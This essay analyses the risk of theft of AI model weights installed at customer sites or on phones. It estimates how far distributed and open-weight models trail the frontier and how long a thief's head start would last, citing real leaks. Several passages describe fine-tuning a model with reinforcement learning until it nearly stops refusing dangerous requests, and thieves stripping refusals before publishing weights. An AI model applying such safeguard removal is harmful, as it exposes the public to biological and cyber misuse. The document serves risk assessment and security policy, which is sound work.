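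Thieves can compress a model more than a company normally would, because they have to unpack the file only once and can accept a slow method. A company serving customers wants weights that its processors can use immediately. The loss of quality from compression still matters for premise 3, since the thief ends up with the compressed copy, which may be no better than an open-weight model.

Network limits remain useful against remote hackers, who have no other way to get the weights out. But someone in the building can remove a disk, or plug in a portable one, and carry it out. Because the developer has encrypted the weights on the disk, the thief also needs the decryption key. A typical key is 256 bits (32 bytes), which is too small for any practical limit on network traffic to stop someone from sending it.

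Developers could also keep part of the model on their own servers. A language model processes text through many layers, one after another, and if the developer kept a few of them, a thief at the customer's site would get an incomplete model. However, every request would have to travel to the developer and back, which rules out offline use. The intermediate results sent to the developer might also reveal something about the customer's data, and customers usually want a local copy so that their data stays on site.

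The hidden layers could instead stay on site in a trusted execution environment. They would take up less protected memory than a whole model, but would be exposed to the same physical attacks. If too little is hidden, a thief may also be able to retrain the missing weights, as attackers did with phone models to get a near-perfect copy. Doing this for a large model would take more data and computing power. How much depends on which layers are missing and whether a similar model is publicly available to copy them from.

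### Which attackers a customer's site can resist

RAND's 2024 report on model weights defines five security levels by the kind of attacker each should withstand. The first two columns of the table below describe these levels. The third is an assessment based on the evidence above, and applies to a commercial site such as a bank's data centre.

| Level | Attacker | Prospects at a customer's site |
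|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Good, since the weights are encrypted and outsiders have no login |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Good, if the vendor maintains the same standards as in its own cloud |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Uncertain, because insiders now include the customer's staff and perhaps a landlord's |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state hacking organisations | Poor, unless the hardware resists physical attacks |
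| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Very poor, especially if the state controls the site |

The biggest change from a developer's own data centre is at SL3. An interposer costs less than $1,000, so a criminal gang could easily afford one. It would be harder to get the skills and to get someone into the room for long enough. Locks, cameras and alarms on the server cases would help, as would a rule that nobody works on the machines alone. But the developer has to trust the customer to enforce all this, and people given weights legitimately have leaked them before.

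For SL4 and SL5, RAND strongly recommends trusted execution environments where they are available, subject to conditions that Pattern Labs and Anthropic summarise. The environment must include protection against physical attacks. The key that encrypts the weights must be created and kept inside it, which effectively rules out an ordinary cloud key service. Auditors must also check in advance that the software doesn't leak the weights. Intel and AMD don't claim to meet the first condition, so a site that uses their chips needs physical security good enough to make up for it. A nuclear weapons laboratory may have such security, but very few commercial customers do.

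The case for premise 1 is therefore weaker for large models than for models on phones, whose weights ordinary users have already copied. No theft from an arrangement like AWS's is publicly known, and a developer could reasonably expect to keep out most remote hackers, but not a determined customer or a state that can send people into the building. Installing models at more sites also makes it more likely that one site will be badly run.

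Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn of attackers who steal encrypted weights and store them until someone finds a way to decrypt them. A customer's disks may hold such a file for years, while researchers keep finding new flaws in the chips that protect it. But if breaking the protection takes months or years, the model will have lost some or all of its lead over other models by the time the thief can use it. The longer the protection keeps the weights secret, the shorter the lag the developer needs before distributing a model.

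## How far distributed and open models trail the frontier

Premise 2 is that distributed models are well behind the frontier. This holds only if developers choose to distribute older or weaker models, because being on a phone or a customer's server doesn't make a model old. Testing the premise also requires deciding which models count as the frontier and how to express the gap between two models in months.

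### Three lags

The distribution lag, as measured here, is how far a developer's distributed model trails the best model that developer has released. The developer sets this lag by choosing which model to distribute.

The open-weight lag is the number of months by which the best open-weight model trails the best released closed model from any company. No single developer controls this lag.

The release lag is the number of months by which the best released model trails the best model inside the companies. Outsiders know least about this lag.

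The lags can add up. If a developer distributes a model that is six months behind its best released model, and that released model is two months behind an internal one, a thief who steals the distributed model gets one that is eight months behind the internal model.

### Measuring a lag in months

The usual method is to find out when a frontier model first did as well as the trailing model does now. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, gives the calculation, which in words is:

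lag = release date of the trailing model − earliest date on which a frontier model scored at least as high

The research organisation Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model released by the Chinese company Moonshot on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. The first closed model to score at least that high was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, which scored 153.5. Kimi K2.6 therefore trailed by five months.

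GLM-5.1, an open-weight model from another Chinese company, Z.ai, came out 13 days before Kimi K2.6 and scored 149.9. OpenAI's GPT-5 had reached 150.0 in August 2025, so GLM-5.1 trailed by eight months. The two open models' scores differed by less than two points, but their lags differed by three months, because the frontier advances in jumps and a small gain in score can move the comparison to a much later frontier model.

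The lag also grows by a day every day until the next open model appears. Epoch AI therefore calculates the lag for each day of a period and averages the results. To allow for errors in the scores, it refits the index on many random resamplings of the test results. An open model counts as having caught up with a closed one if it scores higher in at least 5% of the resamplings.

By this method, open-weight models trailed by an average of four months between January and late May 2026. If the open model's best estimate had to be higher than the closed model's, the average would be six months. The 5% rule favors open models because uncertainty in the scores makes it harder to show that a closed model is better. The average gap in score over the same period was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

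### How far distributed models trail

No one appears to publish a regular measure of the distribution lag, but individual cases give a rough idea. AWS releases Claude models simultaneously, so there is no lag for on-site customers who can get Anthropic's best model. The lag is longer for those who can't get Claude Fable, which led the index used by yaroslavvb in June 2026. Los Alamos received what was then OpenAI's latest reasoning model. Premise 2 is therefore often false for large models at customers' sites.

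OpenAI has been more cautious when releasing weights to everyone. On 5 August 2025 it published gpt-oss-120b, which scores 140.8 on Epoch AI's index. Its hosted model o3-mini, released that January, scores 141.6, so the open model trailed OpenAI's own hosted models by at least six months. Two days after publishing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI released GPT-5, which scores 150.0. A lag measured on the day of release can therefore be out of date within a week, though OpenAI presumably knew GPT-5 was coming.

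Models on phones trail by more because they have to be small. Gemma 2 9B, an open model that Google released in June 2024, scored 119.5. The original GPT-4 scored 126.0 in March 2023, so Gemma trailed the frontier by at least 15 months. The version of Gemini Nano that leaked from Chrome in 2024 has just over a third as many parameters as Gemma, so it probably trailed by more.

However, small models are catching up with old frontier models fairly quickly. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, includes an August 2025 estimate that models able to run on a consumer graphics card match frontier models within a year of their release. Phones have less memory than these cards, so phone models should lag further behind. A developer of phone models may therefore satisfy premise 2 without trying to.

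### How far open-weight models trail

Much of the recent testing concerns hacking, where a capable model could do damage soon after a theft. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which found that recent open models performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. AISI's internal tests had found a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

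AISI tested models on 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher, with five attempts at each. It also had models attack simulated computer networks without help. Attacking one network, "The Last Ones", requires 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did as well on the short tasks as the best closed models from February. On the network "The Last Ones", it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks.

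The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) covers more subjects, including mathematics, science and software engineering. It treats models like students sitting an exam. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the probability that the model solves the task is:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI estimates the model abilities and test difficulties that best fit all the results, then compares each model's ability with the trend of leading American models. In May 2026 it estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had tested, trailed by about eight months. Because the model's weights are open, this estimate of the lag between countries is also an estimate of the open-weight lag.

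CAISI's scores also measure the size of such a gap, with every 200 points tripling the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, and GPT-5.5, which came out in the same month, scored 1260. GPT-5.5 would have about a 93% chance of solving a task that DeepSeek's model has a 50% chance of solving.

CAISI later tested GLM-5.2 as well, in *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). This makes it possible to compare several estimates for one model:

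| Test of GLM-5.2 | Closed model with a similar result | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai's own account of its coding ability | Between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | 2 or less |
| General index used by yaroslavvb | GPT-5.4, March 2026 | 3.4 |
| AISI, short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, February 2026 | 4 |
| CAISI, hacking | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 |
| CAISI, all subjects | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 6 |
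| AISI, simulated networks | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Just under 7 |

Estimates for other models are similar. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* puts the lag of an earlier Z.ai model, GLM-5, at 5.7 months. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 trailed the frontier by six to seven months on hacking. In September, it had found a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. Apart from developers' own claims, nearly all recent estimates are between three and eight months.

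There is less agreement on whether the lag is shrinking. AISI's hacking tests suggest that it is, and AISI's earlier *Frontier AI Trends Report* also described a narrowing over two years, to between four and eight months. But Epoch AI's general estimate rose from three months, for January 2023 to October 2025, to four months in early 2026. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* also shows a widening gap, based on ratings from Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. The best closed model led the best open one by 0.5% in August 2024 and by 3.3% in March 2026. Where the lag has narrowed, distillation may be one cause. The Decoder reports that the US science adviser Michael Kratsios has accused Moonshot of distilling from Anthropic.

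### Why the estimates differ

Some tests have become too easy to separate the leading models. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, CAISI measured 91.4% for GLM-5.2 and 90.9% for Claude Opus 4.8, even though Claude Opus 4.8 is the stronger model overall. An index that includes many such tests will understate the lag.

Developers can also tune a model to public tests, deliberately or by training on data that contains the questions. CAISI guards against this with PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite software tools in another programming language. DeepSeek V4 Pro was 5 percentage points behind Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench Verified, a public programming test, but 16 points behind on PortBench. On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, its model trailed by about two months instead of eight. CAISI had committed to its list of tests in advance, so it could not pick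 the ones that made the Chinese model look worse.

Epoch AI notes that open models generally do worse on private tests and that this probably makes its estimate of the lag too short. The longer estimates therefore matter more to a thief who wants to use a model on real problems.

Long tasks reveal differences between models that short tasks don't. On "The Last Ones", a multi-step hacking test, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. AISI can't tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the hacking skill for the next step or lost track of a long plan. Either way, a model may solve each kind of problem separately and still fail at an attack that combines them.

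Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, got further. In the joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, it reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. The institutes also asked it to exploit 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. The test gives credit for partial progress, so Kimi K3 scored 32%, ahead of GLM-5.2's 24%, without ever achieving the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice. The best American models achieved that for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. The institutes did not give the lag in months, and any single number would hide this difference.

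The measured gap also depends on how testers run the models. AISI did not tune its set-up for open models, and it thinks this made them look slightly weaker than they are. CAISI switched off the filters that developers place around closed models, but not the refusals trained into the weights. This makes its results more relevant to theft, since a stolen copy runs without those filters.

### How far released models trail unreleased ones

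All these estimates leave out the stronger models that developers have not released. The dates in Epoch AI's data give one measure of how far ahead those models are. OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 and released it nearly four months later, on 16 April 2025, and no model released in between scored as high. The released version may have differed from the announced one.

A more recent estimate is much shorter. The evaluation organisation METR has published a chart of scores for Anthropic's models, including some internal ones. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a series of comments on the forum LessWrong, finds gaps of 1.6 to 1.7 points between two internal models and public models of the same date. At the chart's pace of 29 points a year, that is about three weeks of progress. But the estimate assumes that the internal and public models in each pair are versions of the same underlying model,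 so it would miss the lead of an entirely new internal model. METR was also not allowed to share most of the relevant data.

A release lag of three weeks to four months would put open-weight models that much further behind the true frontier. An estimated gap of six months would become about seven to ten months.

### From months to capability

Six months may be a large or a small difference, depending on how fast models improve. Several organisations measure progress by a model's time horizon, the length of the tasks it can complete with a given reliability, where length means the time a human expert would need. If this doubles every D months, a model that trails by L months has a time horizon shorter than the frontier's by a factor of:

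2^(L ÷ D)

AISI estimated in November 2025 that time horizons for hacking were doubling every eight months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. By February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024, and newer models have since exceeded its projections. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* gives a doubling time of 5.7 months for models released since 2024.

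METR's doubling-time estimates, which use a different set of tasks, have also shortened. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the updated figures, gives a doubling time of seven months in the original estimate and about 3.5 months for recent models. In February 2026, METR estimated the doubling time since 2023 at 122.6 days, or about four months, according to a quotation by akimakimov in *AGI Progress Journal*. The margin of error was 99.6 to 149.1 days, so a six-month lag corresponds to a 2.3- to 3.6-fold difference in time horizon.

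The table applies the formula to three of these doubling times.

| Lag | Doubling every 3.5 months | Doubling every 4.7 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2.2 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| 6 months | 3.3 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| 8 months | 4.9 | 3.3 | 2.2 |
| 12 months | 10.8 | 5.9 | 3.3 |

For example, if the frontier model can complete ten-hour tasks and that length doubles every 4.7 months, a model six months behind can complete tasks of about four hours.

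The midpoint of AISI's estimates of the lag fell from eight months to five and a half, but whether the gap in ability also shrank depends on how fast hacking ability was doubling. If it was doubling every eight months in 2025 and every 4.7 months in 2026, the same formula shows that the gap grew slightly, from a factor of 2.0 to 2.3. If it was already doubling every 4.7 months throughout 2025, as AISI's later estimate implies, the gap shrank from a factor of 3.3 to 2.3.

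Time horizons are only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is. A model that can complete tasks twice as long is not necessarily twice as harmful, and the measured horizon depends on how much computing the testers allow. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* reports that GPT-5.3 Codex's time horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5 when it was given up to 10 million tokens to retry hacking tasks it had failed. That increase is larger than the effect of a six-month lag at any doubling time in the table.

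### How the pace of progress changes the gap

When progress speeds up, a lag of the same number of months becomes a larger gap in capability. The most striking recent evidence of a change in pace comes from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in large amounts of text. Pretraining loss measures how poorly the model predicts text it has not seen. It is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so lower is better.

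In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of this measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pachocki argues that developers should use the measure to compare their models and set shared safety standards. The figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5. OpenAI tested them on part of its own code that it had kept out of training.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to these losses, leaving out a model that OpenAI had not released. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. A model six months behind would therefore have trailed by 0.011 on the earlier line and 0.078 on the later one. At the earlier pace, a gap of 0.078 would have taken three and a half years to develop.

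Loss leaves out much of what makes a model capable, so this does not mean that a six-month lag now protects seven times as well. After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results on tasks such as writing code. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve and noted that the measure does not depend on this later stage. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

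The break in the trend may also be partly an artefact. OpenAI tested its models on a small amount of text, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). The figures may not account for a change in how OpenAI divides text into tokens, though that change came with GPT-4o, well before the break. More importantly, two broader capability indices show no such break, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR's researchers hypothesise that this mismatch arises because models differ in how much they benefit from writing longer outputs.

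If the break is real, it may not last. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research at once, around March 2026. On this view, the steep line shows OpenAI catching up, and the pace should fall again once it has. Pachocki expects the opposite, according to Lorica, because he thinks AI could help produce a burst of better training methods as early as 2027.

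If progress slowed, the same lag would leave a smaller gap. With a doubling time of 12 months instead of 4.7, a model six months behind would trail by a factor of 1.4 instead of 2.4. Lags measured in months can also be misleading when progress stalls. thezvi observes that the loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. A company that matched GPT-4's loss just before GPT-5.2 came out would have been almost three years behind, even though its loss was close to that of OpenAI's newest model.

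A developer that wants its distributed model to stay a fixed distance behind the frontier in capability would therefore have to keep adjusting the time lag. A 1.8-fold gap corresponds to a lag of six months if the doubling time is seven months, but only three months if the doubling time is 3.5 months.

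## What a thief gains over models anyone can download

Premise 3 is that a thief gains little beyond what is already available. Most recent estimates put open-weight models three to eight months behind the best closed ones. Someone who steals a closed model may therefore get abilities that no downloadable model has yet, but will lose that advantage when open models catch up.

### Calculating the head start

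The length of that advantage, the thief's head start, follows from the two lags. Suppose a developer distributes a model with a distribution lag of D months, so that the frontier reached this model's level D months earlier. If the open-weight lag is O months, an open model will reach that level O months after the frontier did, which is O − D months after distribution. A thief who needs t months to steal the model loses that much of the advantage. The head start cannot be less than zero, so:

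H = max(0, O − D − t)

If the open-weight lag is six months, the distribution lag is two months and the theft happens after one month, the head start is 6 − 2 − 1 = 3 months. If the distribution lag is six months or more, the head start is zero, however quickly the thief works. The table shows the head start for other lags, also assuming a theft after one month.

| Distribution lag | Open-weight lag of 3 months | Open-weight lag of 6 months | Open-weight lag of 8 months |
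|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| 2 months | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| 4 months | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 6 months | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The top row applies to the AWS customers who can run Anthropic's best released model on site. If someone stole it within a month, the head start would be nearly the whole open-weight lag. Phone models, at the other extreme, trail by a year or more, so a thief usually gets less general ability than a free download offers. That may be why so few people downloaded the leaked copy of Gemini Nano.

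Both lags have to be measured from the same frontier. If a developer's best model is two months behind the leading company's, the model it distributes is two months further behind the industry's best than behind the developer's own. Counting unreleased models as part of the frontier would lengthen both lags equally and leave the head start unchanged.

The formula gives the thief's lead in time, and how much more capable that lead makes the stolen model depends on the pace of progress. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated for hacking, a thief with a three-month lead has a model that can complete tasks about 1.6 times as long as the best free model can.

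### Uneven skills and uneven progress

The formula assumes that one scale can describe a model's capability, but a model's lag can vary by skill. AISI's tests put the lag of the open model GLM-5.2 at four months on short hacking tasks and almost seven months on long attacks on simulated networks. If a developer had distributed a model that was four months behind on both, and a thief had copied it immediately, the thief's head start would have been zero on the short tasks and almost three months on the long attacks. Developers should therefore calculate the head start separately for each dangerous skill.

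The difference could be larger in biology, because some developers remove hazardous texts from their training data. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which this filtering greatly reduced models' knowledge of dangerous biology. If open-model developers filter their data and a closed developer doesn't, a stolen closed model could stay ahead in biology long after open models have overtaken it in everything else.

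The formula also assumes that open models improve steadily, but they improve in jumps, such as Kimi K3. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) describes its release in July 2026 as a shock, because the model approached the performance of leading American models. A release like that can end a thief's head start immediately.

When open developers delay a release out of caution, stolen weights become more valuable, especially for the most dangerous skills, because anyone who has stolen a comparable closed model keeps their advantage while the open developer waits. The Chinese developer Z.ai, for example, held back the weights of GLM-5.3 because of its possible harmful uses and let vetted security partners test it first, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which Z.ai wrote with the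 safety organisation Concordia AI.

A developer deciding how long to wait before distributing a model has to predict how long open models will take to match it. The current open-weight lag is only a guide. If matching the model could take anywhere from three to eight months, and the developer wants no head start even for a thief who steals the weights on the first day of distribution, it has to wait eight months.

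### Why a model not worth stealing may not be worth buying

On the day of distribution, the model is O − D months ahead of anything free. A quick thief gains that lead, but so does an honest customer who pays for the model. If O and D are both six months, a thief gets nothing of value, but customers may have little reason to pay because they could download an equally good model for free.

Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) reported in June that some companies were reconsidering their AI spending and investigating cheaper models.

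A developer can reply that customers pay for more than raw capability. This solves the problem only if the extra value lies outside the weights, since a thief gets everything in them.

| What a customer pays for | Whether a thief gets it too |
|---|---|
| Special skills, such as expertise in one industry | Yes, if training put them in the weights |
| Reliable answers | Mostly, but without the developer's later corrections |
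| Efficiency, meaning good results on modest hardware | Partly, since a compact model is in the file but the software that runs it fastest may not be |
| Support and connections to the customer's other software | No |
| Legal cover | No, and anyone who knowingly uses the copy risks a lawsuit |
| New versions | Only by stealing again |

Investment analysts think support and integration are worth a great deal. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) estimates that a lead on benchmarks has a half-life of six to 12 months, whereas the cost of switching to another supplier doesn't fade. Its example is Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which brings in $2.5 billion a year and is built into customers' systems for testing software and complying with regulations. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, an analyst expects cheap open models to put pressure on prices and asks whether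 Anthropic and OpenAI can stay distinctive through products, customer relationships and trusted performance.

These analysts mainly describe hosted services. A customer with a disconnected server probably gets less day-to-day help from the developer, so the weights make up more of what it pays for. Other companies can also sell support for open-weight models.

Buying from an established supplier also has legal and administrative advantages. In *Discussion w Arthur Mensch, CEO of Mistral AI*, Mensch said that many large companies struggle to use outside software services because each new supplier must go through purchasing and risk checks. Offering the Mistral Large model through Microsoft's cloud avoided much of this, and about 1,000 customers signed up almost immediately. A thief selling a stolen model would presumably fail those checks.

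New versions help the customer more than a one-time thief. Suppose the open-weight lag is six months, the distribution lag is two, and the developer replaces the model every three months. The customer's lead over free models falls from four months just after each replacement to one month just before the next, and averages two and a half. Someone who copied the model once, on its first day, has no lead left after four months. But an employee with lasting access could copy every version, and so could the owner of a phone that runs the model.

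Theft is a bigger problem when an older model has special skills. If a customer buys the model because it is unusually good at finding flaws in software, a criminal has the same reason to steal it. A developer that wants to sell old models safely would do better to charge for support and updates, and to avoid distributing models with exceptional abilities in dangerous fields.

### Who loses from a theft

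A theft can reduce the developer's revenue, help criminals harm the public, or erode one state's lead over another, and the thief's head start matters differently for each of these harms.

Until the free models catch up, a rival with a stolen copy can take revenue from the developer by offering something better than those models. After that, the rival's model is of ordinary quality, although it may still take business from the developer by charging less. Courts can limit the damage if the rival operates openly in a country that enforces the developer's rights.

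Developers will make sacrifices to prevent theft of their newest models. Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that it had delayed training a new frontier model for more than a month to strengthen its protections, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). An older model would give a thief a shorter head start, so protecting it would justify a smaller sacrifice.

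The risk of misuse depends largely on whether the thief publishes the weights. Tse and colleagues distinguish four kinds of users, from ordinary people who rely on ready-made tools to organisations with the resources of an AI developer. Running and fine-tuning the largest models takes expertise and expensive hardware, so a criminal gang that keeps a stolen model to itself may struggle to use it fully. But a skilled team can remove the refusals and publish the result for everyone else. The theft then exposes the public to misuse of the model until the release of a comparable open model, which would have brought similar dangers anyway.

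Even a short head start could be serious if one successful attack would be catastrophic. Someone who needed a stolen model for only two weeks to plan the release of a pathogen could finish before an equivalent became free to download two months later. The harm from spam or ordinary fraud builds up over time, so a short head start matters much less.

How much a state gains from stealing a model depends on the models it already has, which may be better than any open model. In a July 2026 statement, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said a primary concern was that an authoritarian government might build more powerful AI than the United States. He called it "irrelevant" to this concern whether such models have open weights, because the most dangerous one might be trained in secret for the army and security services.

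The formula can be adapted by replacing the open-weight lag with the state's own lag, S:

H for the state = max(0, S − D − t)

Because a state can download open models, S is never longer than the open-weight lag. A model with a distribution lag of two months, stolen one month after it is distributed, is three months behind the frontier. It gives no head start to a state whose secret models are also three months behind, but if the open-weight lag is six months, it gives a three-month head start to a state with no strong models of its own. So the states best able to break into a data centre may gain the least from an older model, if they also have the best models of their own. They would gain more from a model with no distribution lag. A lead of a few months might matter more in a military contest than in business.

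### What two leaks cost

In February 2023, Meta gave a new language model, LLaMA, to approved researchers and government organisations. Within weeks, a recipient had leaked it, and anyone could get it through the message board 4chan. Fortune's *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate* (2023) quotes a description of the leak as the first time a major technology company's proprietary AI model had leaked to the public.

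LLaMA was Meta's newest model, so there was no distribution lag. Meta was not selling it, so the company lost control over its use rather than income. Meta said it would continue its open research. In a letter to Meta that June, Senator Hawley (2023) and a colleague warned that the model could be misused for spam, fraud, malware, privacy violations and harassment. They asked how Meta had assessed these risks before the release.

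By then, LLaMA was becoming less unusual. VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat* describes a wave of new open models and reports that some experts thought the letter endangered open research. In July 2023, less than five months after the leak, Meta published a better model, Llama 2, for anyone to download. After that, people could have used Llama 2 to do any harm that the leaked model made possible.

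The second leak involved a model that its developer considered old. Around 28 January 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted a model named miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, and a link appeared on 4chan the same day. VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* reports that, according to Mensch, an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked it. Mistral had made the model by retraining Llama 2 so that the company could start working with a few customers quickly. The main training finished on the day Mistral released its first public model, in September 2023, so miqu was about four months old when it leaked.

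It was still one of the best models anyone could download. In most early tests it matched or beat Mixtral, the strongest model Mistral had published, according to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*. In some it beat Mistral Medium, which the company sold as a hosted service, and on one benchmark only GPT-4 did better. The leaked copy achieved these results despite being quantised (compressed). A model can be old by its developer's standards and still be better than any model that is free to download, so a developer cannot satisfy premise 3 by comparing the model only with its own newest one.

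Mistral lost exclusive control of a model that competed with its own paid service, but it did not seem very concerned. Mensch wrote that the company had made good progress since then, and suggested in response to the Hugging Face post that the poster "might consider attribution". Companies have an incentive to play down leaks, but Mistral attracted those 1,000 customers with Mistral Large, which it launched after the leak.

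Open models soon overtook miqu. Meta published Llama 3 in April 2024, and the larger version beat Mistral Medium in Meta's own comparison. If Mistral Medium was at least roughly as good as miqu, miqu's head start lasted less than three months.

In both cases, the leaked model was ahead of the free alternatives at first but lost that advantage within months. These are only two cases, and both models were far weaker than today's. Both leaks are also known only because someone published the weights. A government or company that stole a model for its own use would have no reason to announce it, and such thefts may have had quite different effects.

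### Judging a model by what it adds

Premise 3 takes an argument that people usually make about open release and applies it to theft. The argument is that a model should be judged by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) designed a framework for analysing marginal risk in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They found that it was low in some cases, but that there was not enough research to establish it for threats such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. In January 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* described a high-level consensus that the risks of openness should be judged by marginal risk.

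The argument carries over to theft because a developer has no more control over stolen weights than over open ones. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) similarly includes whether comparable capabilities are already available by other means among the considerations for deciding how well to protect a model. US officials also based an export rule on a comparison with open models (see the section on lag as a policy).

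Open release has public benefits, such as independent research and cheaper access, that might justify a small marginal risk. A secret theft gives the public none of these benefits, so the same risk is harder to justify. A developer deciding whether to distribute a model would weigh the value of local access for customers against the chance of theft.

### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

OpenAI compared gpt-oss-120b with existing open models before publishing its weights in August 2025. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company wanted to know whether an attacker could fine-tune the model to reach "High" capability in biology, chemistry or hacking, and whether releasing it would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. For biology, "High" means that a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

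Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) took the role of an attacker in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They assumed the attacker had technical expertise, good training software and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. These assumptions also fit a capable thief, who obtains a finished model and can afford to train it further.

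The researchers first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for answering dangerous requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, with no loss of general ability. They then trained two specialised versions. They trained one to search the web for answers to biology problems and also trained it on expert material, including laboratory protocols into which another model had inserted errors. They trained the other on 264 hacking puzzles, giving it a command line and web access but blocking websites that contained the solutions.

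They compared the results with OpenAI's closed model o3 and with three open models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. In biology, the specialised version of gpt-oss was generally the strongest open model, but mostly by a small margin. It was about level with Kimi K2 on a test of tacit knowledge, the know-how that scientists seldom write down, and slightly ahead of DeepSeek's model at finding errors in protocols. It was clearly ahead of the other open models only on a new test of troubleshooting real experiments. In tests run with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, it scored about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's model with web access, and about the same as o3.

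Training the model to hack achieved little. The specialised version scored below o3 on every test and could not complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or abandoning a promising approach. The researchers estimated that it would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of professional-level puzzles. An attacker might be able to make that many attempts when searching public code in private, but would probably be detected doing so on a live system.

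Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add a little to the biological capabilities of open models without substantially advancing them, and this contributed to the decision to release it. They did not fine-tune the other open models in the same way, so the comparison probably overstated how dangerous gpt-oss was relative to them. But they had few examples of some skills and used fairly simple tools, so a determined attacker might have got more out of gpt-oss. OpenAI also had an interest in the outcome because it wanted to publish the model.

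Although gpt-oss trailed OpenAI's own hosted models by at least six months overall, its specialised version beat o3 by one point on the tacit knowledge test. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that the closed model led by 1.2 points on the same kind of test, and that the best open and closed models were all within five points of human experts. The test may have been too easy to separate the models. But if the similarity was real, an open model six months behind overall would have lacked very little of this skill.

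A developer could run the same study before distributing a closed model by fine-tuning it as a thief would and comparing it with the best open models. For a fair comparison, the developer should fine-tune the open models too, since a thief who can fine-tune a stolen model can also fine-tune an open one.

### What happens when the baseline moves

The main objection to judging each model by what it adds is that every release raises the baseline for the next. Suppose developers consider a release acceptable if it scores no more than two points above the best open model on a test of dangerous skills. After ten releases, open models could score 20 points higher even though every developer followed the rule. Wallace and colleagues warn of this themselves and recommend considering absolute as well as marginal risk. They also expected that even small open models might eventually reach High capability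 if progress continued at a similar pace.

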